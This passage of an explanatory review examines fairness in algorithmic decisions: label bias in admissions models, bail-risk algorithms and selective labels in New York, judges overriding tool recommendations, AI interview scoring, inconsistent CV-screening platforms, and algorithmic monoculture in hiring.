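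The negative baseline suggests another explanation for what happened at Amazon. The admissions officers do not seem to have been biased against men. After allowing for applicants' qualifications, the gap between men's and women's original scores was 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The embeddings apparently missed some qualifications that women had more often, and the model used signs of gender in their place. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Amazon's tool might have penalised the word "women's" for a similar reason, even if the company's past hiring had been fair. The small number of women in its records would not by itself explain the penalty if, for example, women had made up 10 per cent of both applicants and hires. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

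### Why hiding gender is difficult

An obvious remedy is to remove signs of gender from the files before the model reads them. Isley and colleagues did this thoroughly, replacing names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". They then tested whether a model could still tell who was a man. They measured this with the AUC, which researchers also use for models of child abuse. Here, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman.

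| What the model received | How well it recognised gender (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original files | 99.6% |
| Embeddings of the redacted files | 81.3% |
| Rubric features | 61.7% |

Redaction therefore left a good deal of information about gender in the text, and an audit study can miss bias based on that information. Redaction turns the male and female versions of an application into the same document, so a model that reads redacted files will treat them identically and pass the audit perfectly. It can still learn to mark down subtler patterns that are more common in women's applications.

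Two other common remedies also did badly. *Orthogonalisation* adjusts the embedding to remove everything related to gender. If it succeeds completely, women's share of the places must equal their share of the applicants, which penalises them if they are better qualified on average. In this experiment it produced a weaker class and still left moderate bias. *Marginalisation* scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two scores. It removes all the bias that the audit can detect, including the baseline bias against men. But that bias partly made up for women's missing qualifications, so deserving women lost places when it was removed.

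### Scoring against a rubric

Isley and colleagues had more success by giving the model only what admissions staff consider relevant, instead of trying to delete everything suspicious from a rich description of the applicant. The researchers drew up a rubric of 396 features from the staff's scoring guide and from watching the staff work. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. A language model read each file and filled in the features. A simple statistical model then learned to predict the biased scores from these features.

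This model showed almost no bias in the audit at any level of *b*. It also admitted the classes with the highest scores and the most even balance of men and women of all the methods tested. When the researchers judged the classes by earlier grades and standardised test scores instead, the model remained competitive but did not always come first.

Adding the embeddings to the rubric made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the deserved ones. When labels are biased, extra data can help a model predict the bias, and an engineer who checks the model only against the same labels will mistake this for an improvement. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), challenges the common assumption among engineers that extra data can only help because a model can ignore whatever is useless.

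The experiment's design partly favoured the rubric. The researchers invented the bias and made it depend on gender alone, whereas a real selector's prejudice might depend on a career break or a part-time job. They also treated the officers' scores as correct. The officers had used the guide that the rubric came from, so the rubric should reproduce their scores well. If the officers had undervalued some kind of applicant, the test could not have detected it.

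A further check partly addresses this criticism. The researchers repeated the exercise with the first-year grades of students who had enrolled in 2024, adding the bias to the grades instead of to the officers' scores. The rubric model again chose stronger students than the embedding model did, and the balance of men and women changed much less as the bias grew. But these students had all been admitted, so the check provides little evidence about applicants the officers turned down. The results were similar when the researchers favoured white applicants instead of men. All the evidence still comes from one master's programme.

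Rubrics also have practical drawbacks. Building this one took repeated work with admissions staff, who had to explain what they were looking for. The language model that fills in the features could add its own biases, and a few features shifted when only the applicant's apparent gender changed. A rubric that leaves out group membership also prevents an institution from deliberately considering it, which some would want to do to make up for past exclusion.

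The most serious weakness is that biased labels can still distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service and the selectors undervalue women, the model may learn to give public service little weight. Isley and colleagues tested this kind of bias by adding points for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still passed the audit and admitted more women than the embedding model. But the quality of its classes declined as the bonus grew, eventually falling below the embedding model's, because the favoured subjects were items in the rubric.

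An admissions office could look for such distortions, since staff can read the name and weight of each feature in a rubric. They might notice that public service counted for almost nothing. To correct this, they would have to agree on how much it should count, which they can't determine from the old scores or the model.

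## Comparing an algorithm with bail judges

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether he came back for his hearings and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome, or label, is recorded only for people whom an earlier decision-maker let through. An admissions office has the same problem, since it never sees grades from the applicants it rejects.

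Any comparison between an algorithm and judges lacks outcomes for the people the judge jailed but the algorithm would release, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. These cases matter most to anyone who hopes to reduce the number of people in jail. When the judge released someone the algorithm would jail, a researcher can look up what happened.

### How missing outcomes can flatter an algorithm

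Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge sees in the courtroom that 50 of them have a relative present who promises to bring them back. If released, 10 per cent of those 50 would miss a hearing, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The judge releases the 50 who have a relative present and jails the rest.

The court now has outcomes for 50 people, 5 of whom missed a hearing. A model trained on these records estimates that people with this file miss court 10 per cent of the time, so it recommends releasing all 100. If a researcher then fills in the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same file, the model appears to release everyone while missed hearings stay at 10 per cent. In reality, 30 of the 100 would miss a hearing, the 5 already recorded and 25 of the 50 who were jailed.

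The judge in this example used her extra information well. Another judge might be swayed by a defendant's smart suit, even though it doesn't predict whether he will turn up in court, and then the model's estimate would be about right. The files and recorded outcomes look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

### Lenient and strict judges

New York City's courts happen to supply that evidence because they assign judges to hearings by a rotating calendar. Among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge a defendant gets is close to random, so the judges see similar defendants. Yet *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports a difference of nearly 25 percentage points in release rates between the most and least lenient fifths of judges.

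In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 comparable cases. The strict judge releases 800 people and the lenient one releases 900. A researcher has the algorithm pick the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900, and treats them as if the court had jailed them too.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge, then algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 900 | 800 |
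| Missed a hearing | 144 | 180 | 130 |
| Share of those released | 18% | 20% | 16% |

In this invented case, 50 of the 100 people the algorithm picked to jail had missed a hearing, which leaves 130 missed hearings among those it would release. The strict judge released the same number of people and had 144 missed hearings, so the algorithm chose better. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm had to assess. But it can only test the effect of jailing more people, and it can't show how the defendants whom even lenient judges jail would have behaved if released.

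### The New York study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan applied this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about three-quarters of whom judges had released. Their model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law then required judges to consider.

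The judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

The team simulated a policy of jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk. The policy would have cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in failures to appear. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the algorithm also did better than the judges on rearrest and violence.

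These headline figures still depend on outcomes for jailed people, which the team estimated from released defendants with similar files. The same step went wrong in the example of the vouching relatives. The comparison between judges is firmer evidence. The second most lenient fifth of judges had less crime than the most lenient fifth because they jailed more people. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing about half as many additional defendants. Over that range, whatever the judges noticed in the courtroom did not make up for their mistakes. The larger claim, that the city could have safely jailed 42 per cent fewer people, extends the result to defendants whom few judges released.

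Other evidence suggests that judges predict poorly. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2.

The algorithm's effect on the racial makeup of the jail population depended on the constraints the team set. When it ranked people by risk alone and jailed as many as the judges had, Black defendants' share of those in jail rose slightly, from about 57 to 60 per cent. When the team also required equal release rates for every racial group, that share fell to about 49 per cent, and crime still fell by about 23 per cent. Using the algorithm to jail fewer people without changing the crime rate would have cut jailing by roughly two-fifths among Black defendants and slightly more among Hispanic ones.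 These two groups made up nearly nine-tenths of the people in jail, so they would have received most of the additional releases, though the jail population's racial makeup would have changed little.

### Defendants of equal risk

Kleinberg and colleagues counted who would end up in jail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) asked whether an algorithm treats Black and white defendants alike when they would behave the same way once released. They divide defendants into those who would commit misconduct, meaning they would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and those who would not. Within each group, they subtract the share of Black defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing from the share of white defendants. They measure discrimination as the average of the two gaps, weighted by group size. A gap counts as discrimination whatever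 its cause, even if the algorithm is accurately using information that is correlated with race.

They worked with 595,186 cases from the same city and years, decided by 268 judges, and built a model like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. They set its threshold to release 73 per cent of defendants, the same share as the judges had released.

The calculation requires only group averages, so it doesn't matter that nobody can sort the jailed defendants into the two parts individually. Arnold and colleagues estimated these averages by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. In the table of two judges above, misconduct rises from 18 per cent at a release rate of 80 per cent to 20 per cent at a release rate of 90 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 22 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent. The researchers drew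 such lines, and more flexible curves, through the results of all 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6 per cent of white and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

The same technique gave the share of all defendants in each group who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. It was 22.6 per cent for white defendants and 21.3 per cent for Black defendants. Dividing these figures by the first pair gives the top row of the next table. The bottom row follows from the algorithm's overall release rates.

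| If released, the defendant would | White defendants recommended for release | Black defendants recommended for release |
|---|---|---|
| Commit misconduct | about 65% | about 49% |
| Not commit misconduct | about 85% | about 83% |

The weighted average of the two gaps, before rounding, is 7.9 points. This accounts for about three-quarters of the 10.4-point difference between the algorithm's release rates for white and Black defendants. A simpler model, based on a tool that many US courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. Analyzing only released defendants would have shrunk the main gap by just 1.2 points, so missing outcomes distorted this measure less than one might expect.

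Most of the gap comes from the top row, the defendants who would have misbehaved if released. The algorithm released white defendants in this group more often. Among defendants who would have behaved well, and so had the strongest claim to be free, the difference was small, and Arnold and colleagues could distinguish it from zero only when the algorithm released few people.

This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems. "Equal risk" here means an equal chance of recorded misconduct, which includes rearrest. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some Black defendants in the top row behaved no differently from white defendants in the bottom row.

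### Whether the two studies conflict

The judges in these courts released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points. The algorithm's gap was 10.4 points at the same overall release rate. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, Arnold and colleagues attributed around two-thirds of the judges' gap to discrimination in a companion study. That would be a little under 5 points, compared with 7.9 for the algorithm, so by this measure the algorithm was less fair than the judges.

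This result and the New York study's can both be true if an algorithm built purely for accuracy can predict better than judges and still treat the races less evenly. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm also slightly increased the Black share of the jail population when it ranked people by risk alone. The share fell only when the designers required it to. The two studies' models also had different targets, since one predicted missed hearings and the other predicted missed hearings and rearrests together. An employer or a court that reads only the summary of the New York study could easily buy an algorithm without the racial requirement and expect the results of one that has it.

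*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traced the gap to the inputs and tried to remove it. Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Biased policing and prosecution could explain this difference. A model that adds points for convictions then scores Black defendants too high. A conventional model gave them risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

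The correction adjusts each input before training. If Black defendants had on average 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants who would behave the same way, the researchers would subtract 0.5 from every Black defendant's count. Because the behaviour of jailed defendants was unknown, they again used the lenient and strict judges to estimate these differences. The corrected model had no gap in risk scores by their definition, and its mean squared error was 12.1 per cent lower.

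Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but they attribute the gain in accuracy to their correction for missing outcomes, which a designer could make without any concern for race. The subtraction also requires the court to enter each defendant's race, which could count as disparate treatment. They describe an alternative that keeps the same inputs and restricts the weights so that the differences cancel out.

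### When judges see the scores

The simulations replace the judge with the algorithm. Real courts almost always give the judge a score or a recommendation and let her decide.

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep the least risky quarter of non-violent offenders out of prison, so the state gave judges a risk score to use in sentencing. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021) that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell, and the judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

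Age was part of the explanation. Young offenders reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges continued to treat them leniently. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the judges were also weighing culpability, while the tool predicted only reoffending. Courts have long shown young people mercy because they consider them less to blame.

Ludwig and Mullainathan call this kind of mismatch *omitted payoff bias*, meaning that the algorithm leaves out something the decision-maker legitimately cares about. They think it is worse in sentencing than in bail, where judges have a narrower question to decide by law. This bias also weakens the case against human judges, because a researcher who measures only reoffending will count a judge's decision as an error if she departs from a prediction to pursue another aim.

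They argue more broadly that algorithms in criminal justice have disappointed because people build and buy them carelessly. They describe algorithms as fragile, since one poor choice of label, data or threshold can ruin the result. They do not want judges to follow even a good algorithm every time. The algorithm draws on more cases than any judge has seen, but a judge can see things in the courtroom that are not in the file. The difficulty, which they call the *override problem*, is knowing when this extra information improves the judge's decision and when it misleads her.

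New York City began work on its own pretrial release tool in 2014, when it had about 11,000 people in jail, because officials thought judges were setting bail for many defendants who would have come back to court anyway, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Scott Levy of the Bronx Defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, objected, "You're codifying these structural inequalities into the tool." According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design organisation that worked on the project, the builders analysed more than 1.6 million cases and compared release recommendations and false positive rates across racial groups. ideas42 also tried to design the tool so that judges would use it.

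The courts introduced the tool in November 2019. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped to build it and so have a stake in its reputation, report these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommended release | 31.7% | 41.1% | 9.4 points |
| New tool recommended release | 83.9% | 83.5% | −0.4 points |
| Judges released, with the new tool | 69.4% | 72.0% | 2.6 points |

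The new tool removed almost all of the racial difference in recommendations, but the judges' decisions reintroduced some of it. They released Black defendants at a rate 14.5 percentage points lower than the tool recommended, and white defendants at a rate 11.5 points lower.

The judges' prejudice may have contributed to this, but they may also have known something relevant about the people they detained. The selective labels problem applies here too, because nobody can observe whether a defendant the judge jailed against the tool's recommendation would have come to court. New York's bail reform also took effect in January 2020, partway through the period, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the tool. They do show that judges can make unequal decisions even when the tool's recommendations are equal.

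### An attempt to make people fairer with explanations

If people override recommendations unevenly, a designer might try warning them about bias as they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this on 48 laypeople in the United States, who read profiles of people and decided whether to grant them parole. The researchers took the criminal histories from the records behind the COMPAS dispute and repeated each one in profiles of Black and white men and women, so race and sex gave no information about who had reoffended.

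Each participant worked under three conditions: alone, with a recommendation from what they were told was an AI, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were simulated and balanced so that they contained no useful information, and the charts were randomly generated. Accuracy stayed near 60 per cent in all three conditions. The gap between each person's accuracy on Black and on white candidates, regardless of which was higher, averaged 26.6 points when they worked alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people fairer.

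A simpler explanation is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. When deciding alone, each person judged only four candidates of each race, so one lucky guess changed the accuracy for that race by 25 points. An unbiased person who was right 60 per cent of the time would show an average gap in accuracy between the races of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these, so the whole decline could be due to chance differences shrinking as the number of decisions grew. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers to be insignificant, but this calculation suggests otherwise.

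They also found that the share of parole refusals that went to people who had reoffended rose from 45 per cent without the chart to 63 per cent with it. The first figure is odd because half of the candidates had reoffended, and a group that is right 60 per cent of the time on such a set must be right in more than half of its refusals taken together. An average of each person's score can be lower when some people refuse parole only once or twice, so this result may also be partly due to the small number of decisions.

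This experiment provides no good evidence that explanations help, but they may, and a version with equal numbers of decisions could test this. Participants also found the charts harder to use, and could identify which group the AI was supposedly biased against only 60 per cent of the time. Researchers have had more success in medicine. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a skin cancer study that tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's advice. With one of them, doctors diagnosed better than either the doctors or the algorithm did alone.

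### From a simulated policy to a deployed one

The estimate of 42 per cent less jailing applies only if a court follows a well-built algorithm in every case. Many courts and prisons have bought worse algorithms. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a review of 19 risk tools in use that rated their predictive accuracy as moderate at best. They also point out that US regulators require trials of a new drug before doctors can prescribe it but require nothing similar of an algorithm before judges see its scores. A court could run such a trial by showing judges the scores in a random half of its cases. This would measure how judges use the scores, which a simulation based on old records cannot do.

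Bail law can also change after the data are collected. The New York simulations cover defendants from 2008 to 2013, when judges could set bail in most cases. Data Collaborative for Justice (2026) reports that by 2024, after the reform, they could legally do so in only 34 per cent of the city's cases. Those cases involve more serious charges, so an estimate based on the old mix may not hold for them. Across the state, the share of misdemeanour cases in which judges set bail or sent the defendant straight to jail fell from 14 per cent in 2019 to 4 per cent in 2024. The legislature achieved this mainly by forbidding bail for most minor charges, which required no prediction about individual defendants by a judge or an algorithm.

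## Consistency in hiring, within one employer and across many

A defendant whose release depends on which judge is sitting that day has the same complaint as a job applicant whose interview depends on which recruiter opens the file. Both can argue that decision-makers should treat like cases alike, a principle of fairness that philosophers usually trace to Aristotle. Noise in these decisions violates the principle directly, and removing noise is supposed to be the main strength of machines.

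The principle leaves open which cases count as alike, so in a sense even the admissions program at St George's satisfied it. It also leaves open whose decisions it covers. When one employer applies the same rule to all its applicants, their results don't depend on which recruiter they get. But if every employer applies the same rule, an applicant who does badly under it will do so wherever they apply.

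### The same interviews, scored twice

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same recorded interviews using the same guide. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. Their comparison covers 1,019 applicants who answered five standard questions.

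The tool turns each recording into text and scores only the words, from 0 to 5. Its developers trained it on human experts' ratings of more than 125,000 interviews. The four recruiters, from an international recruitment firm, watched or listened to the recordings. When all four scored the same 100 applicants, the correlation between their scores was 0.66, so a good deal of the variation in those scores could be noise.

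The table shows who would have made each shortlist. The minority applicants are mostly Black and Hispanic people, who are underrepresented in technology jobs.

| Group | Women | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the comparison | 41% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37% | 30% |
| AI tool's top quarter | 52% | 37% |
| AI tool's top tenth | 58% | 42% |

The recruiters gave so many applicants the same score that the top tenth and the top quarter had the same cut-off, so both groups contained the same people.

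The recruiters' shortlist resembles the pool of applicants more closely than the tool's does, so whether the tool was fairer depends on whether the people it scored highly were better candidates. To find out, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80 per cent of them. An AI score one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) went with a 7.2 percentage point greater chance of having a new job or role, against 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation, the tool's score went with an increase of 6.8 points and the recruiters' with only 0.9. Higher scores from the tool also went with more senior job titles, while higher scores from the recruiters did not.

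Neither score predicted well who found a new job or role. The tool's accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation, and the recruiters' for less than 1 per cent. Finding a job also depends on other employers' decisions, which may be biased too. More than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, used the interview platform at the time. If some of the employers who later hired these applicants relied on the same tool, its scores would have partly caused the hiring they predicted. A more direct test would compare the later job performance of the women whom only the tool shortlisted with that of the men whom only the recruiters shortlisted.

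The design also leaves it unclear why the shortlists differed. An applicant's accent, voice or face could influence the recruiters but not a program that read only a transcript. The tool may have favoured more women because it was a machine or because it had less information about the applicants. An employer could test this by giving its recruiters only transcripts. If having less information explains the difference, the employer could get much of the benefit without buying the tool.

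Avery and colleagues found signs that the recruiters treated similar cases differently. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days, so the time of day should not have affected the scores. But their scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday and rose again in the evening. Scores they gave later in the day also predicted careers less well. The tool's scores for the same interviews showed no such pattern.

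The first answer seems to have influenced how the recruiters scored the rest, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. Some of this could reflect real ability, since a person who answers one question well may answer them all well. But adding the later answers steadily improved the tool's predictions and hardly improved the recruiters', which suggests that the recruiters learned little after the first few minutes.

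The recruiters also bunched their scores together, with nearly half between 3 and 4 out of 5, which made it hard to tell good applicants from very good ones. The experiment included only four recruiters, so it cannot show how common these habits are, but all three also appear in earlier research on human judgement.

### What recorded interviews cost

Many applicants never reached this stage. Before the interviews, Avery and colleagues had randomly divided 3,296 applicants into groups. In the control group, who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 per cent continued, compared with 68 per cent of those invited to a live video call with a person and 40 per cent of those asked to record their answers alone. Recorded interviews therefore cut continuation by 45 percentage points and live ones by 17. The live group had only 94 people, so the 17-point estimate could be off by about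 10 points either way.

Well-qualified applicants dropped out too. Of those with at least a college degree, 87 per cent continued in the control group, but only 41 per cent did when they had to record an interview. Men and women were about equally likely to continue in the control group, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The tool favoured women, which more than restored their share of the shortlist but did not help those who had already dropped out.

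The AI scoring seems to have deterred few people. Telling applicants that AI would assess them, instead of the hiring team, lowered completion by 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of sound alone lowered it by 6 points. In a separate experiment, 606 people with suitable skills imagined being invited to an interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35 per cent of applicants, while those who imagined a live one guessed 21 per cent, so the recorded group expected more competition. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8.

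This fits a theory, described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), about how applicants judge selection procedures. Applicants value consistency, but they also want job-related questions, a proper chance to perform, an explanation and respectful treatment. A recorded interview can be perfectly consistent and still seem unfair. An employer does not have to choose between consistency and seeming fair, because a tool that works from transcripts could in principle score live interviews too.

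### An AI interviewer and human judges

Applicants may mind a machine less if it can hold a conversation with them. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

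In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire after reviewing the interview and a standardised test. The experiment therefore tests whether a machine can collect information well, not whether it can judge applicants fairly.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of the applicants whom the agent interviewed and 8.70 per cent of those whom a person interviewed, a relative increase of 12 per cent. With the agent, the share of all applicants who started work was 18 per cent higher, and the share still employed after a month was 17 per cent higher. PSG's recruiters had mostly expected the agent to conduct worse interviews. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the staff hired after interviews with the agent were no less productive.

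In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian attributes the gains to consistency. Interviewers had up to 14 topics to cover, and the AI agent covered more of them than the recruiters did and varied less in how it followed up. But coverage differed only slightly, with 42 per cent of the agent's interviews counting as comprehensive, compared with 39 per cent of the recruiters'.

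The groups also differed in who evaluated the applicant: a recruiter evaluated the applicants they had interviewed, but had taken no part in the agent's interviews they evaluated. Recruiters scored the agent's interviews higher, but relied on them less and on the language test more. Some of the improvement could have come from having someone other than the interviewer evaluate the applicant. PSG could test this without AI by having its recruiters evaluate one another's interviews.

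The experiment's best-known result on fairness comes from a survey in which 3.30 per cent of respondents in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent in the human group. Only 14 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and it measured only perceived discrimination. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, there was no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* takes the survey as a sign that AI interviewers avoided some of the biases found in other AI systems, but the survey can't establish that. A fall in perceived discrimination is still valuable, since people who expect unfair treatment may not apply.

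Applicants accepted the agent more readily than recorded interviews. When PSG offered a choice, 78 per cent chose the agent, although 5 per cent of those assigned to it ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. The applicants were seeking entry-level call-centre jobs, so technology workers in the United States might react differently. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

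### Identical CVs, different scores

AI hiring tools can give the same CV different scores. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. Its staff created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria's scores for the CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of ten copies of a technologist's CV the same score.

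Differences of this size can decide an application. In a second round of tests described in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, and two of the ten identical legal officers fell below that threshold. The platform also applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. The same scripted answers to its AI interviewer scored from 4.9 to 6.0 across sessions.

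Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written, including one with a placeholder where the applicant's degree should have been. Privacy International suggests that these CVs repeated more of the advertisement's words.

Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models and now let recruiters override the scores. It added that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. This defence is reasonable, since the four recruiters in the interview experiment disagreed too. Testing two people's CVs on trial accounts also cannot show how noisy such products are in general. But an employer that buys a tool for its consistency should send it the same CV several times before trusting it. The platform could also average several scores for each CV, though this would not remove the preference for CVs written by ChatGPT.

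### One vendor and the four-fifths rule

When thousands of applicants go through the same vendor, consistent errors can do more harm than noisy ones. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

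The games measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, and the model recommended applicants who played more like the staff. On average, it recommended 58 per cent of applicants. The researchers did not see the final hiring decisions. They treat the remaining applicants as rejected because positions drew about 2,400 applications on average and a recruiter was unlikely to look beyond the recommended ones.

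US regulators compare groups' selection rates using the *four-fifths rule*, which divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below 0.8 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the hiring procedure shows *adverse impact*. This can prompt an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Over all its positions together, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the rule is meant for individual jobs, and pooling can hide failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

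| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 66 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.82 |
| Finance | 42 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 108 of 200 | 114 of 200 | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the test, but the combined figures pass comfortably. The vendor's favorable treatment of warehouse applicants does not help someone applying for the finance job.

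Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact in each position that had enough applicants of known race. They found it against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. Some of these positions were popular, so the first group received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants, and the second received 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. These disparities occurred even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from every model.

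Stanford HAI's summary says the system "discriminated" in these positions. The study supports a narrower claim, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also had no human baseline, so the figures do not show whether recruiters would have done better. About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, so the study probably missed some affected positions.

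The four-fifths rule protects every group, and the AI tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment also falls short of it. Across the three jobs, men were only about 65 per cent as likely as women to reach the tool's top quarter, which is below the rule's 80 per cent threshold. Women were about 84 per cent as likely as men to reach the recruiters' top quarter, which is above it. An employer that adopted the tool to help women might have to show that the tool's scores identify better workers.

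### Rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics served many employers, its records also show what happened to people who applied for several jobs. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each model had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, these figures would have been about 3 per cent (0.418⁴) and less than 0.02 per cent (0.418¹⁰).

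The rejections clustered partly because the models shared their inputs. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so if someone played badly one afternoon, the result counted in every application they made during that time. Different employers also sometimes used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues call this dependence on the same or similar algorithms an *algorithmic monoculture*.

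Some clustering of rejections would occur without any algorithm, because weak applicants tend to fail everywhere. The researchers try to account for this with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections there were no more clustered than expected by chance. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that make human recruiters agree. The comparison therefore shows that the pymetrics results differ from what independent employers would produce with equally good applicants, but not how much of the excess clustering comes from the monoculture.

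In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply for only some jobs. When the simulated applicants chose among positions that shared applicants with their own, they had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the models' decisions had been independent of each other, 10 applications would have been enough.

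The records cover one vendor with an unusual method and end in 2022, before employers began to screen CVs with large language models. Most people in them applied only once, so the 4 per cent figure applies to a small minority. Current tools might produce more clustering if many vendors build on the same few language models, or less if their scores are as unstable as Talenteria's were.

### Whether a monoculture excludes more people

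The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman raised the moral objection in 2022. One employer's odd rule does limited harm because the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, but if every employer adopts it, those people can be shut out of work altogether. Creel and Hellman consider this wrong even when the excluded people don't share a race or sex.

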